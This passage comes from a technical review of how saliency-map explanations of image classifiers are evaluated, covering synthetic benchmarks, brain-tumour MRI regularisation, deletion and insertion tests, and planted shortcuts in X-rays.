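| Penalty on the gradient | 3.46 | 94.6% |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 3.50 | 92.9% |
| Yang and colleagues' own penalty | 2.26 | 93.1% |

*Leakage into the null block (lower is better) and accuracy on BlockMNIST, from Yang and colleagues.*

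IG-SUM-NORM, Chen and colleagues' attribution penalty, reduced leakage by only 4%, and the curvature penalty increased it. Yang and colleagues conclude that high curvature does not cause leakage. Their own penalty acts on the gradient of a quantity that combines the logits of all the classes, instead of the gradient for one class.

Their measure is a length, not a share of the whole map, so it also falls if training makes all the slopes smaller. The drop from 3.66 to 2.31 may therefore overstate or understate how far adversarial training moved the map towards the digit. Still, the other methods had only a small effect, which is a reason not to treat a steady map as a correct one.

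### Removing pixels and retraining

Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph, so Shah and colleagues adapted remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a test that Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. ROAR blanks out the highest-scoring pixels in every image and trains a new network on the result. If accuracy hardly falls, the removed pixels cannot have been essential for the task. Retraining is necessary because a network that has never seen blanked-out images may fail on them for that reason alone.

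The adapted test, DiffROAR, compares the two ends of the ranking. One new network learns from images that keep only the top $k$ percent of pixels, and another from images that keep only the bottom $k$ percent:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

If the first network reaches 70% and the second 40%, the score is 30 points. A random ranking scores 0 on average. A negative score means the pixels with the steepest slopes were less useful for classification than those with the flattest.

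Standard models scored poorly. The vanilla gradient scored above zero on the house numbers of SVHN, but did no better than a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it scored below zero whenever $k$ was less than about 40%. The gradients of robust models scored above zero on all four datasets at every $k$ below 100%, and stronger attacks during training raised the scores further. For three other architectures trained on CIFAR-10, at $k$ = 20%, standard models scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, while adversarially trained ones scored about 15.

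These results depend on the new network learning the same features as the old one, an assumption that Shah and colleagues acknowledge. They also describe a case in which the test is useless. If every pixel is positive for one class and negative for the other, any single pixel reveals the label, so no ranking is better than another.

The new network can also learn the label from the shape of the blanked-out area, which *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) calls class information leakage. For example, blanking out exactly the pixels of a handwritten 0 leaves a hole in the shape of a 0. Robust models' gradients tend to follow the outlines of objects, so leakage could raise these models' DiffROAR scores. Shah and colleagues got the same results when they filled the gaps with random noise instead of zeros, but a noisy gap can still have a recognisable outline.

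*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) objects that earlier ROAR comparisons ranked some attributions by signed scores and others by absolute size. It also favours tests that keep the high-scoring pixels over tests that remove them. These criticisms affect DiffROAR less, because its main experiments rank every gradient by absolute size and half of each score comes from keeping the top pixels.

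BlockMNIST and DiffROAR have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that adversarial training makes the vanilla gradient more faithful. But in BlockMNIST, the label depends on a single object.

### Labels that depend on several objects

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested rules that involve more than one object. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels with white objects at random positions. The objects are a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. Any of them can be absent, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 groups of images.

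A rule assigns a label to each group. Under the two simple rules, the label depends only on whether the large box is present, or only on whether the letter is A or B. Under the first of five complex rules, it is 1 if both boxes are present and 0 otherwise. The other four are conditional:

| Object that sets the condition | If it is present, the label depends on | If it is absent, the label depends on |
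|---|---|---|
| Small box | Large box | Letter |
| Large box | Small box | Letter |
| Small box | Letter | Large box |
| Large box | Letter | Small box |

*The four conditional rules in SMERF, from Kim and colleagues.*

Under the "both boxes" rule, three groups have the label 1: both boxes alone, both with an A, and both with a B. The other nine have the label 0. Kim and colleagues generated 6,000 training images for each group labelled 1 and 2,000 for each group labelled 0, so that the two labels were equally common. They then trained a small convolutional network on all 36,000 images.

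The network was tested on 500 new images from each group to check that it had learned the intended rule. Many groups differ in only one object, so comparing them shows the effect of that object. For instance, adding the small box to an image with only the large one should change the prediction, while adding a letter should not. The network was right on every image in ten of the groups. It was right on 96.8% of images with both boxes and an A, and on 97.6% of those with both boxes and a B, so the letter had a slight influence, but far less than the boxes.

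For an image with both boxes, a correct map marks the two boxes and leaves the letter unmarked. When only one box is present, the label depends on the absence of the other, which no object in the image represents. Kim and colleagues list no objects that a map should mark in these images, and they do not score how well the maps for them focus on relevant objects.

Their main measure is the share of the map's total score that falls on the relevant objects, and they also report the share on the irrelevant ones. If a map has a total score of 10, with 6 on the boxes, 3 on the letter and 1 on the background, the shares are 0.6 and 0.3. A map succeeds if the first share is above 0.5. They also measured overlap, keeping only as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the relevant objects contain. They then divided the area these pixels share with the relevant objects by the total area covered by either.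 Overlap can miss lower scores on an irrelevant object. In their example, each pixel scores 1 on the relevant object and 0.8 on the irrelevant one. The overlap is perfect, although the irrelevant object holds 24% of the total score.

The first share is lenient in another way, because it adds the two boxes together. A map that puts its whole score on the large box would get a perfect result even for a rule that requires both boxes.

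### Results on simple and complex rules

On the simple rules, most attribution methods put more than half of the score on the right object on average. The exceptions were the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and the closely related DeConvNet. Feature leakage may explain the low scores of the first two, since a box or letter can appear almost anywhere and a nonzero gradient at an empty place can therefore be correct. Irrelevant objects also received part of the score, and the relevant object's share shrank as the number of objects in the image grew.

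Every method did worse on the complex rules. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT averaged close to the 0.5 threshold, and Grad-CAM fell further. Kim and colleagues also counted successes in the groups that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. The only method that succeeded in all such groups for a complex rule was a version of LRP on the "both boxes" rule, which had only two such groups.

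Some groups of images scored worse than the averages suggest. Under the second conditional rule in the table, an image with the large box and the letter B has the label 0 because the small box is missing, so Kim and colleagues expect a map to mark the large box. This group had the lowest score for 13 of the 15 methods and variants, and most of them marked the letter more strongly than the box. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under all seven rules, so a person could not have worked out from its maps which rule a network followed.

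The tests of complex rules used a larger network and more training images, which might account for part of the drop. However, the much larger convolutional networks AlexNet and VGG-16 showed the same pattern. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the scores fell further, and in the worst groups every method scored far below the threshold even on the simple rules.

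### Robust models on the same rules

Kim and colleagues repeated the tests on adversarially trained models. The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad gave better maps for these models than for the standard ones when the rules were simple, which agrees with the results on BlockMNIST. The other methods improved little or not at all. With complex rules, every method's score fell sharply, as it had for the standard models.

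This comparison between rules shows that adversarial training did not remove the gap, but not that it made the maps for complex rules worse. Kim and colleagues report accuracies for each group only for the standard models, so it is less certain that the robust models followed the intended rules equally closely. They also did not test attribution regularisation or a larger learning rate, so any conclusion about those methods is an inference.

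### Why one score per pixel cannot express "both"

Even a map with a perfect score in SMERF would leave out part of the rule. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if the large and the small box are present and 0 if not. Three different networks could compute

$$f_{\text{both}} = ab, \qquad f_{\text{average}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b), \qquad f_{\text{either}} = a + b - ab$$

All three networks return 1 when both boxes are present. With a baseline of no boxes, integrated gradients follows a path on which both inputs equal $\alpha$, as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. In the first network the slope for $a$ is $b$, which averages 1/2 along the path. In the second it is always 1/2, and in the third it is $1 - b$, which also averages 1/2. By symmetry, the same holds for $b$. Integrated gradients therefore assigns 1/2 to each box in all three networks, although removing one box lowers the output to 0 in the first, lowers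 it to 1/2 in the second and leaves it at 1 in the third.

The vanilla gradient gives each box a value of 1 in the first network, 1/2 in the second and 0 in the third. These values distinguish the three networks, but the heatmaps for the first two look identical once each is rescaled to its brightest pixel.

The effect of an absent object is even harder to show. With only the large box present, the "both" network returns 0, and integrated gradients give both inputs a score of 0. The vanilla gradient gives the missing box a slope of 1, because adding it would change the answer. In an image, that slope would fall on the empty places where the box could go, which don't count as correct under SMERF's scoring. Similarly, a map for the meadow classifier can mark the fence but cannot show that the fence matters only because the photograph is dark.

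Scores for pairs of inputs can separate the three networks. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) defines such a score by applying an attribution twice:

$$a_{ij} = A_i\big(A_j f\big)$$

Here $A_j f$ is the score of input $j$, treated as a new function of all the inputs, and $A_i$ then attributes that function to input $i$. For the "both" network, integrated gradients give $a$ the score $ab/2$. Attributing this score to $b$ gives $ab/4$, which is 1/4 when both boxes are present. The same calculation for the other networks gives:

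| Network | Score of each box | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Average | 1/2 | 0 |
| Either | 1/2 | −1/4 |

A positive pair score means that the two boxes work together, and a negative score means that either can replace the other. Each box also has a score for its pairing with itself, which is 1/4 in the first network, 1/2 in the second and 3/4 in the third. This score and the pair score add up to 1/2 in all three networks, so reducing the pairs to one score per box loses the information about whether the boxes work together or can replace each other.

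Interactions between pixels are difficult to compute because there are so many pairs. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and even the 196 patches a vision transformer divides it into form 19,110 pairs. *H-Sets* (2026) reports that some exact methods for computing interactions are impractical for images, and it searches for small sets of interacting pixels instead.

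Robustness training does not remove this limitation, because a robust model that follows the "both boxes" rule still has to combine the boxes, and its map still has one score per pixel. The limitation does not explain the low scores in SMERF, because a map there only had to put most of its score on the right objects.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The BlockMNIST and SMERF tests, from 2021 and 2022, did not include transformers. The closest recent test of compound rules is *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025), which used short lists of symbols instead of images. The labels followed combinations of AND, OR and XOR, with XOR defined as "exactly one". Schwenke and Atzmueller applied 14 attribution methods to small convolutional networks and two-layer transformers. About three quarters of the original networks reached 100% accuracy.

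Each list also contained inputs with no influence on the label. A method failed on a list if it scored any input needed for the answer below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. If an AND is true, all its inputs are needed, but if it is false, one false input is enough. For OR it is the other way round. In this and an earlier study, Schwenke and Atzmueller found that no method captured all the needed information in every situation, and that pair scores helped distinguish the rules. They did not train any of their networks adversarially, so the direct evidence on complex rules in robust models still appears to be from 2022.

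Studies of larger transformers use real photographs, without planted rules. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight convolutional networks and transformers. A method's rank on convolutional networks did not reliably predict its rank on transformers. Attention rollout gave stable but poorly localised maps. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 methods on ten architectures and found none of the earlier methods reliable on every family of vision transformers. SMERF's ranking of methods may therefore not hold for larger transformers.

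Most newer synthetic images again follow simple rules. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places one of six geometric shapes on a crowded picture from the *Where's Waldo?* books, so the background doesn't help predict the label. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes a method in which researchers change parts of an image and use the resulting changes in the prediction as the correct answer, so they don't have to assume what the network has learned.

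In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) varied the role of a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. They trained standard convolutional networks on each set and applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP. All five marked the watermark strongly regardless of the training set. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps marked the watermarked area, while its role in training explained at most 3%.

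Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to conspicuous structures, much as an edge detector does. But the maps may have been partly right, because the watermark affected some predictions even in the networks trained without watermarks. Their probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat fell from 90% to 87% when half the test images had a watermark. The watermark interfered with these networks' predictions, whereas the first group had learned to use it as evidence for "dog", yet the maps looked much the same for both groups.

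## Brain scans where maps moved closer to the tumour

For real medical scans, unlike synthetic images, the correct map is unknown. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) evaluated a form of attribution regularisation by measuring localisation and faithfulness separately. The maps moved closer to the tumour, but the faithfulness tests gave conflicting results on whether faithfulness had improved.

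Akter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to classify brain tumours as meningioma, glioma or pituitary tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They divided the slices into five groups, or folds, keeping all slices from one patient in the same fold. They then trained five times, each time testing on the fold they had left out.

This grouping matters because slices of the same head look alike. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) trained networks on the same 3,064 slices with and without grouping. Their ResNet-50 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the three tumour types) of 93.9% with grouping and 98.2% without.

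### A penalty on maps that do not follow the image

The standard models minimised cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For the regularised models, Akter and colleagues added Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), a penalty that Pillai and colleagues had introduced in 2022:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \sum_i L_i, \qquad \lambda = 0.25$$

Akter and colleagues use the term transformation consistency for the idea that flipping a scan from left to right should flip its saliency map too. This differs from stability as other researchers measure it, because the map is supposed to change in a predictable way.

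Let $x_i$ be a scan, $T_i$ a random crop that may include a flip, and $g_i$ the Grad-CAM map for the class the network predicts for the original scan. There are two ways to get a map for the altered scan. One is to compute the map first and then crop and flip it, which gives $T_i(g_i(x_i))$. The other is to crop and flip the scan first and then compute the map, which gives $g_i(T_i(x_i))$. The penalty compares the two results:

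$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\, g_i(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\, g_j(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two Grad-CAM maps have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap. The numerator grows as the two maps of the same scan become more alike. The denominator adds the similarities to the maps of all the altered scans in the 16-image batch. The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how much a difference in similarity counts.

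Suppose a batch has three scans. If the similarity is 0.9 for one scan's own pair of maps and 0.3 and 0.1 for the other two scans, the penalty is 0.41. If the scan's own similarity drops to 0.5, the penalty rises to 0.75. If all three similarities are equal, the penalty is 1.10, however high they are. The denominator therefore prevents the network from achieving a low penalty by producing the same map for every scan.

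This penalty includes neither the outline of the tumour nor the effect of covering part of the scan, so any improvement in localisation or faithfulness would be a side effect.

The crops could be as small as 8% of the scan, so some of them probably left out the tumour. Akter and colleagues acknowledge that the crops may exclude relevant anatomy. They also did not measure transformation consistency, which the penalty was meant to improve. They show a few flipped scans on which the regularised model's maps look more alike than the standard model's, but these examples don't show how much consistency improved overall.

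### More of the map inside the tumour

Akter and colleagues measured localisation against radiologists' outlines of the tumours. They used the pointing game and relevance mass accuracy, the share of the map's total score that lies inside the outline:

$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{tumour}} M_p}{\sum_{p} M_p}$$

where $M_p$ is the score of pixel $p$. The pointing game rose from 27.24% (±3.76) to 36.02% (±4.00) and relevance mass from 11.17% (±1.60) to 18.01% (±2.70). The figures in brackets are standard deviations across the five folds. Both scores improved for all three tumour types, and both gains are about twice the spread between folds or more.

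Even with the penalty, the map's highest point was outside the tumour in almost two thirds of the slices, and 82% of the total score lay outside it. Localisation scores were lowest for pituitary tumours, where the pointing game score rose from 7% to 13%, although both models classified more than 94% of these slices correctly. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may be part of the problem, because each cell here covers 32 by 32 pixels and can easily extend beyond a small tumour.

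Every run used the same random seed, 42, so the five folds show how much the scores vary with the choice of patients but not with the seed.

### Tumour type without the tumour

A map that misses the tumour may still be correct, because a network can do well on this dataset without looking at the tumour. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified the tumours with high accuracy from images that contained no information about them. They think this was possible because radiologists chose which slice of each brain to include. For example, a pituitary tumour grows at the base of the brain, so a slice chosen to show it will pass through that level. A network could recognise the level from the surrounding anatomy.

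Li and Oluwadare found further evidence of this when they tested 44 networks, trained on complete slices, on slices with only some regions visible. Balanced accuracy was 80% to 93% when only the area outside the tumour was visible, and 36% to 48% when only the tumour was visible, compared with 33% for guessing.

These figures probably understate how much the tumour matters. The networks had never seen a tumour on an empty background, so they may have failed because the images were unfamiliar. The slices without the tumour look much more like the training images. A hole where the tumour was might also reveal its position and shape. Still, an accuracy of at least 80% without the tumour means the rest of the slice contains a lot of usable information.

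When a network relies on that information, a map that moves into the tumour is an improvement only if the network also relies more on the tumour than before, and localisation scores cannot show whether it does.

### Removing and restoring parts of the scan

Researchers usually test whether a network relies on the pixels a map highlights by altering the image in the order the map ranks them. In the deletion test, they remove the highest-ranked pixels first and record the probability of the class after each step. The test score is the area under this probability curve. A low score is good, because the probability should fall quickly if the network uses the pixels ranked highest. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high score is good.

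Suppose a scan is divided into four equal regions: the tumour, the base of the skull and two patches of background. Suppose also that the network gives "pituitary tumour" a probability of 0.9 if the tumour or the skull base is visible, and 0.3 if both are hidden. Two maps rank the tumour first, but one ranks the skull base last and the other ranks it second.

| Order of removal | Probability at the start and after each removal | Deletion score |
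|---|---|---|
| Tumour, background, background, skull base | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.825 |
| Tumour, skull base, background, background | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.525 |

The first score is (0.9/2 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3/2) / 4, where the two ends of the curve have half weight. The second map scores better because it highlights both regions the network can use.

Both maps score 0.825 on the insertion test, because the probability starts at 0.3, jumps to 0.9 when the tumour appears and stays there. A map that concentrates on the tumour can therefore score very well on insertion and badly on deletion if the network has a second source of evidence.

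Akter and colleagues also used Iterative Removal of Features (IROF), which removes whole regions instead of single pixels. They divided each scan into 70 superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar brightness, and removed them in order of their average score. IROF measures how far the probability falls, so a higher value is better.

| Measure | Standard model | With the CGC penalty |
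|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63 ± 1.91% | 94.87 ± 1.56% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

*Averages and standard deviations across five folds, from Akter and colleagues.*

Insertion improved by 0.05, deletion got worse by 0.05, and region removal stayed the same. Both changes are smaller than the spread between folds. The two models used the same folds, so the difference within each fold would be more informative, but Akter and colleagues give only each model's average and spread. Localisation clearly improved without a matching gain in faithfulness, and Akter and colleagues claim no more than that. The results do not show that the penalty made the maps less faithful.

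The averages also hide large differences between tumour types. For meningioma, the penalty improved deletion from 0.69 to 0.41 and region removal from 0.44 to 0.53, but lowered insertion from 0.96 to 0.90. For glioma, insertion rose from 0.81 to 0.92 while region removal fell from 0.42 to 0.39.

The standard model's scores may also partly measure how the network reacts to damaged scans. Meningioma had the highest area under both curves, 0.96 for insertion and 0.69 for deletion, and pituitary tumours had the lowest, 0.43 and 0.07. A network that tends to predict meningioma whenever much of the scan is missing would produce this pattern with almost any map. As pixels were removed, the predicted probability of meningioma would stay high, while that of pituitary tumour would fall sharply. Akter and colleagues did not test for this explanation.

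### What fills the gap

Removing a pixel from an image means replacing it with another value, and the choice of value affects the score even for a simple model. Suppose the output is $x_1 + 3x_2$ and the two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.5. Replacing each pixel with black (0) lowers the output by 0.9 and 1.5 respectively, so the best map ranks the second pixel higher. Replacing each with mid-grey (0.5) lowers it by 0.4 and 0, which reverses the order.

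*Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and several kinds of replacement for deleted pixels, including noise, single values and local averages. In this real network, too, the methods' ranking by deletion score depended strongly on the replacement. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, also conclude that existing tests do not compare saliency maps fairly, because each test has its own hidden assumptions.

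*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the study of breast MRI scans, includes a useful control that removes parts of the scan in random order. The network was a vision transformer that classified scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It was only 57% accurate on 116 test scans. The researchers filled the removed patches with black or white values outside the range of any real scan, or with the darkest value in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which leaves the removed patches out of the transformer's calculations.

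| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

*Deletion scores on breast MRI scans (lower is better), from* Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations.

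With black patches, the best map beat the random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best maps beat random by 0.176, and HiResCAM beat it by 0.095. Both tests used the same network and maps. The extreme black values probably disrupted the network so much that it hardly mattered which patches were missing.

These shifts are larger than the 0.05 difference between the two brain tumour models. Akter and colleagues used the same procedure for both models, but the choice of replacement could still indirectly favour one of them, because two networks may react differently to the same unfamiliar image.

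The amount removed at each step matters too. In the breast study, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tied over the whole deletion curve, but rollout did better over the first 30% of it (0.110 to 0.117). A common version of the test removes 1% of the pixels at a time. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) applies deletion to microscope slides so large that the evidence may cover less than 0.01% of the image. The first 1% removed can then include all the evidence, and the curve cannot show whether the map ranked it first or lower within that 1%. The paper therefore starts with much smaller steps and increases their size as deletion proceeds.

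IROF fixes the regions in advance. If a scan of 384 by 384 pixels is divided into 70 superpixels, each contains about 2,100 pixels on average. If a small tumour shares a superpixel with the tissue around it, the test removes both together, so it cannot separate their effects.

### Hiding which pixels are missing

Remove and Debias (ROAD), the test that Bhusal and colleagues used on adversarially trained models, addresses the choice of replacement. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, developed it to reduce class information leakage through the shape of the removed area. They describe the leakage with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one thing tells you about another:

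$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image, $C$ is the class and $M$ is the mask, the list of removed pixels. The left side determines how well a new network can classify the altered images. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the remaining pixels add to the mask, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The last is the information about the class that the mask would add once the altered image is known.

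If every removed pixel has the same fixed value, anyone can recover the mask from the image. The last term is then zero, and the information in the mask counts in full. To find out how much information the masks carry, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one attribution method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the complete images.

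ROAD fills in each missing pixel with a noisy weighted average of its neighbours, which makes the mask hard to detect. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves the equations for all of them together. The noise keeps a network from learning to recognise the averaging.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was about zero when removed pixels were replaced with a fixed value, and about 0.6 with ROAD. ROAD also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining the network, from 0.15 to 0.84 for one order of removal and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. Researchers can therefore skip the retraining that remove-and-retrain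 tests need, which cuts the computing time by about 99%.

A correlation of 0.6 still leaves room for disagreement. Rong and colleagues point out that some of it may be legitimate, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels but poor at ranking the relevant ones. Medical scans may also be harder to fill in than the small photographs of CIFAR-10. If the removed area covers only the middle of a tumour, filling it with an average of the surrounding pixels may leave something that still looks like a tumour. Akter and colleagues did not use ROAD, so whether it would have resolved the disagreement between their tests is unknown.

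### A regularised transformer with better scores

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) reports much more favourable results for attribution regularisation in vision transformers. Jiao, Chen and colleagues agree that making Grad-CAM maps consistent does not guarantee that the network uses the same evidence before and after the image is flipped, so they regularise a different attribution, computed by covering and uncovering parts of the image.

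They divide each image into 16 regions and begin with a black picture. A search method called LIMA restores one region at a time, each time the one that most improves a score $q$. The score is higher if the restored regions are enough for a confident prediction, and if removing them from the full image makes the predicted class less likely. The search stops when the predicted class reaches a probability of 0.7.

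During training, the flipped image should lead to the same regions in the same order. At each step, let $r^*$ be the region that should come next and $r$ any other remaining region. The penalty averages

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(q(r) - q(r^*) + \delta\big)$$

over all such pairs. It is zero only if the right region beats every other one by at least the margin $\delta$. A second term penalises the network if the chosen regions together do not reach the required probability. Jiao and colleagues apply the penalty only to images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, and for which the search has found a small region.

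| Network and training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, standard | 93.6% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| ViT-B/16, CGC | 92.6% | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
| ViT-B/16, Jiao and colleagues' penalty | 93.3% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |
| ViT-L/16, standard | 92.2% | 0.15 | 0.431 | 0.140 |
| ViT-L/16, CGC | 90.1% | 0.13 | 0.386 | 0.126 |
| ViT-L/16, Jiao and colleagues' penalty | 91.9% | 0.23 | 0.549 | 0.021 |

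*Results on a 100-class version of ImageNet (lower is better for deletion), from Jiao and colleagues.*

For the smaller transformer, the new penalty raised insertion by 52% and lowered deletion by 62%, while accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points. Attribution regularisation can therefore improve both scores at once. CGC, the penalty from the brain tumour study, made both scores worse on the same network and gave mixed results on the larger one. For these transformers, Jiao and colleagues based CGC on Grad-ECLIP, a newer gradient method, but measured stability, insertion and deletion with LIMA's maps. The CGC results therefore do not show whether Grad-ECLIP's maps became consistent, as CGC was meant to make them.

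The training also resembles the test. In the insertion test, LIMA restores regions of a black picture and records the probability of the predicted class. The penalty trains the network on similar pictures to raise that probability for the chosen regions. The deletion test records the probability that remains after the chosen regions are removed, which is also part of the score $q$. The network may have come to rely on a few compact regions, as Jiao and colleagues intended, or it may only have become better at recognising fragments on a black background. A deletion test that fills the removed regions differently, as ROAD does, would help to distinguish these explanations.

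The penalty shrank the average region LIMA finds from 55% of the image to 31%, and this change in size could account for much of the rise in stability from 0.14 to 0.27, even if the regions did not follow the flip any better. Jiao and colleagues measure stability as the overlap between the regions found before and after a flip, dividing the area they share by their combined area. If the combined area exceeds two thirds of the image, they multiply the result by the fraction of the image left uncovered. Two regions of 55% placed at random would score about 0.08, because together they cover 80% of the image and the multiplier is only 0.2. Two random regions of 31% would score about 0.18.

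Tests that do not depend on LIMA or black backgrounds show smaller effects. In the pointing game with Grad-ECLIP, the smaller transformer's score fell from 86.6% to 86.4%, while the larger one's rose from 49.1% to 55.9%. For a ResNet-50 trained with the penalty, accuracy on cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled photographs rose by an average of 0.55 percentage points. This improvement is small, but it is better evidence that the penalty made a network less sensitive to such changes, because the test does not use saliency maps.

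### Training on masked inputs

Jiao and colleagues' training accustomed the network to masked images, but it also favoured particular regions. In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues proposed in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* to train on masked inputs from the start, without favouring any part of the input. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a language model that learns by filling in words randomly replaced with a mask symbol. The share of masked words varies from none to all, so the model is trained on every degree of missing information.

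To find the importance of word $i$ for an output $y$, they replace the word with the mask symbol and measure the change in the logit:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

Deletion tests rely on the same comparison. According to Madsen and colleagues, such scores are faithful only if the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way (validity) and the scores correctly predict the effect of altering the input (agreement). Standard models usually fail the validity condition because they are not trained on masked inputs.

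For the brain scans, the equivalent would be to train the classifier on slices with random regions masked, then use the same mask as the natural replacement for missing pixels in the deletion and insertion tests. In this dataset 23% of the slices show meningioma, 47% glioma and 30% pituitary tumours, so a network that has learned well from fully masked slices should return roughly those probabilities for a blank one. If the standard model predicts "meningioma" whenever much of the scan is missing, this training would correct it.

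Akter and colleagues did not train their models this way, and Madsen and colleagues did not test images, so the benefit for medical scans is an inference. Such training may also lead a network to use several regions in place of one that is often missing, and its deletion curves would then fall more slowly even with a good map.

Training the network on masked scans, however many, would also not guarantee that the scores predict the effect of masking several regions together. In the example with four regions, masking only the tumour or only the skull base leaves the probability at 0.9, so each would get a score of zero. Masking both lowers the probability to 0.3. The two scores correctly predict the effect of masking either region alone, but not the effect of masking both.

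## Planted shortcuts in X-rays and the people who looked for them

The brain tumour classifiers may have recognised slices by their surroundings, but nobody planted that shortcut, so nobody knows exactly what a correct map would mark. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut themselves and testing whether a saliency map would reveal it to someone who doesn't know it is there.

Measuring accuracy cannot replace such a test. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that test images often contain the same shortcuts as the training images. A network that relies on these shortcuts keeps its high score until it is tested on images from elsewhere.

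### Making a network depend on a hospital tag

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations of a network's predictions would reveal a fault that its user doesn't know about. In their example, an engineer receives a trained network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its images.

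They used hand X-rays covering five stages of bone age, knee X-rays covering five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a shortcut to the training images of one class, which for the hands was the pre-puberty stage. The shortcut was a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blur of the background. They counted the tag and the stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible.

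To check that a network had come to rely on the shortcut, they added it to new images and watched the predictions. If $j$ is the class that had the shortcut in training, the spurious score of a network $f$ is

$$P\big(f(x \text{ with the shortcut}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to the other four stages, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to pre-puberty, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues kept networks scoring above 0.85 as shortcut models and those scoring below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts as clean models.

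This check does not need a saliency map, and it shows reliance on the tag more directly than a map could. But only someone who already suspects the tag would think to run it.

### Three ways to compare the maps

Adebayo and colleagues computed attributions with the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They used SSIM to measure how similar two maps were, treating scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

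| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high value |
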